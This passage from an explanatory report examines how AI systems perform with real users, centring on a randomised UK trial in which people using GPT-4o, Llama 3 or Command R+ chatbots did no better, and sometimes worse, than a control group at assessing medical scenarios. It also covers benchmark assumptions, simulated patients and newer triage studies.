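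Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user, a cheaper substitute for participants, on some of the study's conversations and tested it on new questions. With training, the correlation between the simulated user's accuracy with AI and real people's rose by more than 0.2. It is unclear how well such a simulator would predict people's use of a much stronger model.

Kulveit and colleagues propose reporting how well people and AI do as a team alongside the AI's solo scores. Developers would still run solo benchmarks first, then test with simulated users and finally with real ones. A chatbot that will give medical advice to the public is an obvious candidate for testing with real users. Besides the quality and speed of the work, Kulveit and colleagues want developers to measure what people learn, how much mental effort they put in, whether they rely on the AI appropriately and how well the team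 recovers from misunderstandings.

They expect shared test platforms and commercial recruitment to reduce the cost, as has happened with clinical trials. Measuring trust and mental effort is a harder problem, because the established methods rely on surveys or trained observers, which would be impractical for a leaderboard with hundreds of entries. Developers will want to use signals from usage logs instead. Kulveit and colleagues warn that developers should confirm that such a signal measures what they think it does before optimising it. In the programming study, a developer who chose between the two CodeLlama models by how often people accepted each model's suggestions would have picked the one that saved no time.

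## Medical chatbots used by the public

Many people ask chatbots about their symptoms, and language models do very well on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge reaches the people who ask. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read descriptions of an illness, imagined it was their own and decided what to do about it.

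The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service. Each person worked through up to two of ten scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

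### How the trial scored an answer

Participants first chose the healthcare service they needed. The five options, from least to most urgent, were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the best option, and only that option counted as correct. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

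Participants then named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Four other doctors had listed the conditions they would consider for each scenario, without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers pooled their lists. A response counted as correct if at least one condition matched the pooled list, allowing for misspellings. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so naming more conditions could only raise the chance of a correct response.

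To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario and the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | about 47% | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* by heise online. They fit the paper's finding that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

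Because the assignment was random, the trial shows that using these chatbots made people worse at naming conditions than using their usual sources would have. It found no significant difference in the choice of care, which probably matters more because a patient who reaches the right service can be diagnosed there. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The trial also shows that a difference between models can matter little to users. GPT-4o alone chose the right care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 alone. But the paper's significance tests imply that both groups of users were within about 2 points of the control group, so they differed from each other by at most about 4 points.

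### Where people lost the answer

When the chatbots were given the whole scenario, an average of about 95% of their responses mentioned a relevant condition. When people described the scenarios themselves, the average fell to about 69% of conversations (65.7% for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+). Users then left many of these correct suggestions out of their final answers, of which only about 34% on average contained a relevant condition.

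The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Under the trial's scoring rule, a user who copied every suggestion would have been right about 69% of the time. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people judge medical advice from chatbots, likewise found that people did not always recognise inaccurate advice.

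Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could say. One user withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions.

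The chatbots made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the chatbot began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused too much on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed errors and redirected the conversation, so a bad reply didn't always lead to a bad decision.

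### One headache described in two ways

One scenario describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) includes messages from two participants who had read this scenario and consulted GPT-4o.

The first user reported a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room, fluids, painkillers, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. A user who followed this advice would have chosen self-care, at least three steps below the right answer on the five-point scale.

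The second participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and also mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance, because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

The first user had left out that the headache began suddenly. GPT-4o could have recovered this detail by asking how the headache started, as a doctor probably would. The first user's message also gave some reason for concern already, because it mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which GPT-4o cited as warning signs in its reply to the second user. The user's omission and the model's failure to ask both contributed to the bad advice. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that nobody knows why such small changes in wording had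 such a large effect.

A person using a medical chatbot acts both before the AI produces its output, by deciding what to type, and after it, whereas in the simple model the person acts only after.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

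The exam scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios users found hard. Some of this is noise, since only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage. But an exam question also gives the model the facts that a doctor would have to draw out of the patient, along with a list of possible answers. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, finds that most of the models' accuracy on such questions comes from the answer choices.

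The researchers then repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the results for people. They also varied far less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

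When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people typically scored only 2 or 3 points higher at choosing care, and no higher at naming conditions. One likely reason is that one model given one instruction describes a case in much the same way each time, while people leave out different things. The simulated customers used to test service agents had a similar fault. More varied simulated patients might predict people's results better, but this trial tested only one basic version.

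*MedRoundsQA* treats simulated patients as a cheap step before studies with people. In one of its tests, language models and doctors in specialist training questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that even a cooperative simulated patient can reveal weaknesses that exam questions don't, although it can't show how a frightened or forgetful person would answer the same questions.

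### Assumptions built into a benchmark

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that the main problem with medical benchmarks is their unstated assumptions about how people will use the models. A test that gives the model a doctor's full description of a case and scores its reply assumes that patients write like doctors, say everything in one message and follow the advice. Making the questions harder or better written would not remove those assumptions.

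They used data from Bean and colleagues' trial to estimate how much each assumption matters, by removing them one at a time.

| What the test includes | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's description in one message | 95% | – |
| A patient's description in one message | 83% | 12 points |
| A patient's description over a whole conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The patient's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

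Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the first two drops "task assumptions", because developers can test them with conversation records. A benchmark built from patients' own messages could therefore reveal about half the gap. The last drop depends on an "outcome assumption", that people will act on what the model tells them. Testing it requires data on what people decide.

The split is approximate because the 12 and 19 points would change if the researchers removed the assumptions in a different order. All the figures also come from one trial. The last drop depends partly on the scoring rule, because people named fewer conditions than the chatbots had suggested and so had fewer chances of a match.

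As a remedy, the paper proposes a "BenchmarkCard", a short form published with each benchmark. It records who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the test allows a conversation, and whether it treats the model's answer as the final decision. A hospital could compare the card with its own plans, then test the assumptions that don't match, first with conversation data and then in trials with people. Nobody has tested whether such cards improve decisions about which systems to use.

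Raman and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system needs realistic testing however capable it is, in reply to the objection that better models will make this unnecessary. The figures partly support them, because 30 of the 61 points were lost after the model had already named a relevant condition. More medical knowledge alone wouldn't recover those points, though a model that explained its suggestions better might.

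The paper is less convincing when it contrasts medicine with coding, where it says tests represent real use. METR's merge study found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Those tests also depend on an assumption about the next person to handle the output.

### What the trial cannot show

Bean and colleagues compared three finished models without varying their training. Their trial is strong evidence that models with high scores on medical questions may not perform as well with users, but it doesn't show that optimising for those scores made the chatbots harder to use. The same failures might have occurred if the models had been trained without any medical benchmark.

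The participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows how it began and doesn't have to pick that detail out of a written case, but may be too frightened or unwell to describe it clearly. It is therefore hard to guess which way the role-play skewed the results. However, *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, also identified users who gave incomplete context, so role-play isn't the only reason people leave things out.

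The scenarios covered common conditions, which may have helped the control group because people can recognise a familiar illness or find it quickly with a search engine. A chatbot might offer a bigger advantage with a rare disease.

All three models are now old. OpenAI told The New York Times (in an article republished by The Star) that it had retired the version tested and that the models behind ChatGPT had become significantly better at health questions since the trial.

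### Evidence from newer models

No published trial seems to have used models from 2025 or 2026 to repeat this comparison between the public and a control group, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. The closest candidate is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople-large language model collaboration in China*, a registered trial in which 6,360 people used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have been published.

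In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a model with real patients in 2025, but the users were health workers at two Nigerian clinics. The workers had a three-year diploma and no medical degree. In each of 660 visits, a worker saw the patient, wrote a care plan, read the model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient independently. For 491 of the visits, the doctor also rated both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which was which.

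The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. University doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. A developer who relied on the notes-based ratings would have concluded that the system worked.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. For tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's decisions as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the useful ones, much like the British participants choosing among suggested conditions. Much of the advice was unhelpful to begin with, so poor selection was only part of the problem. The advice improved when the model received the symptoms the doctor had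 recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'.

Other recent studies tested chatbots without users. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put ten questions in each of five areas, including cancer and vaccines, to five popular chatbots. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic. Tiller's team had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards bad answers, according to a summary of *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), so ordinary users would probably see a lower rate. The audit did not measure what people would have done with the bad advice.

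Chatbots' advice on where to seek care has improved less than might be expected. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. OpenAI launched a dedicated health tool in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the format of such tests can affect how often models appear to fail.

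Chatbots seem to have become better at asking for missing details. OpenAI told The New York Times that its current models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the model used in the trial. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google researchers built a chatbot that asks for context before it answers. People who brought their own health questions rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot, even though they waited longer for an answer. These ratings don't show that people made better decisions. In the study of everyday choices described earlier, people who had answered an assistant's questions were more satisfied but missed more of its mistakes.

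Google has also tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six conversations. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients would have done better or worse without the chatbot.
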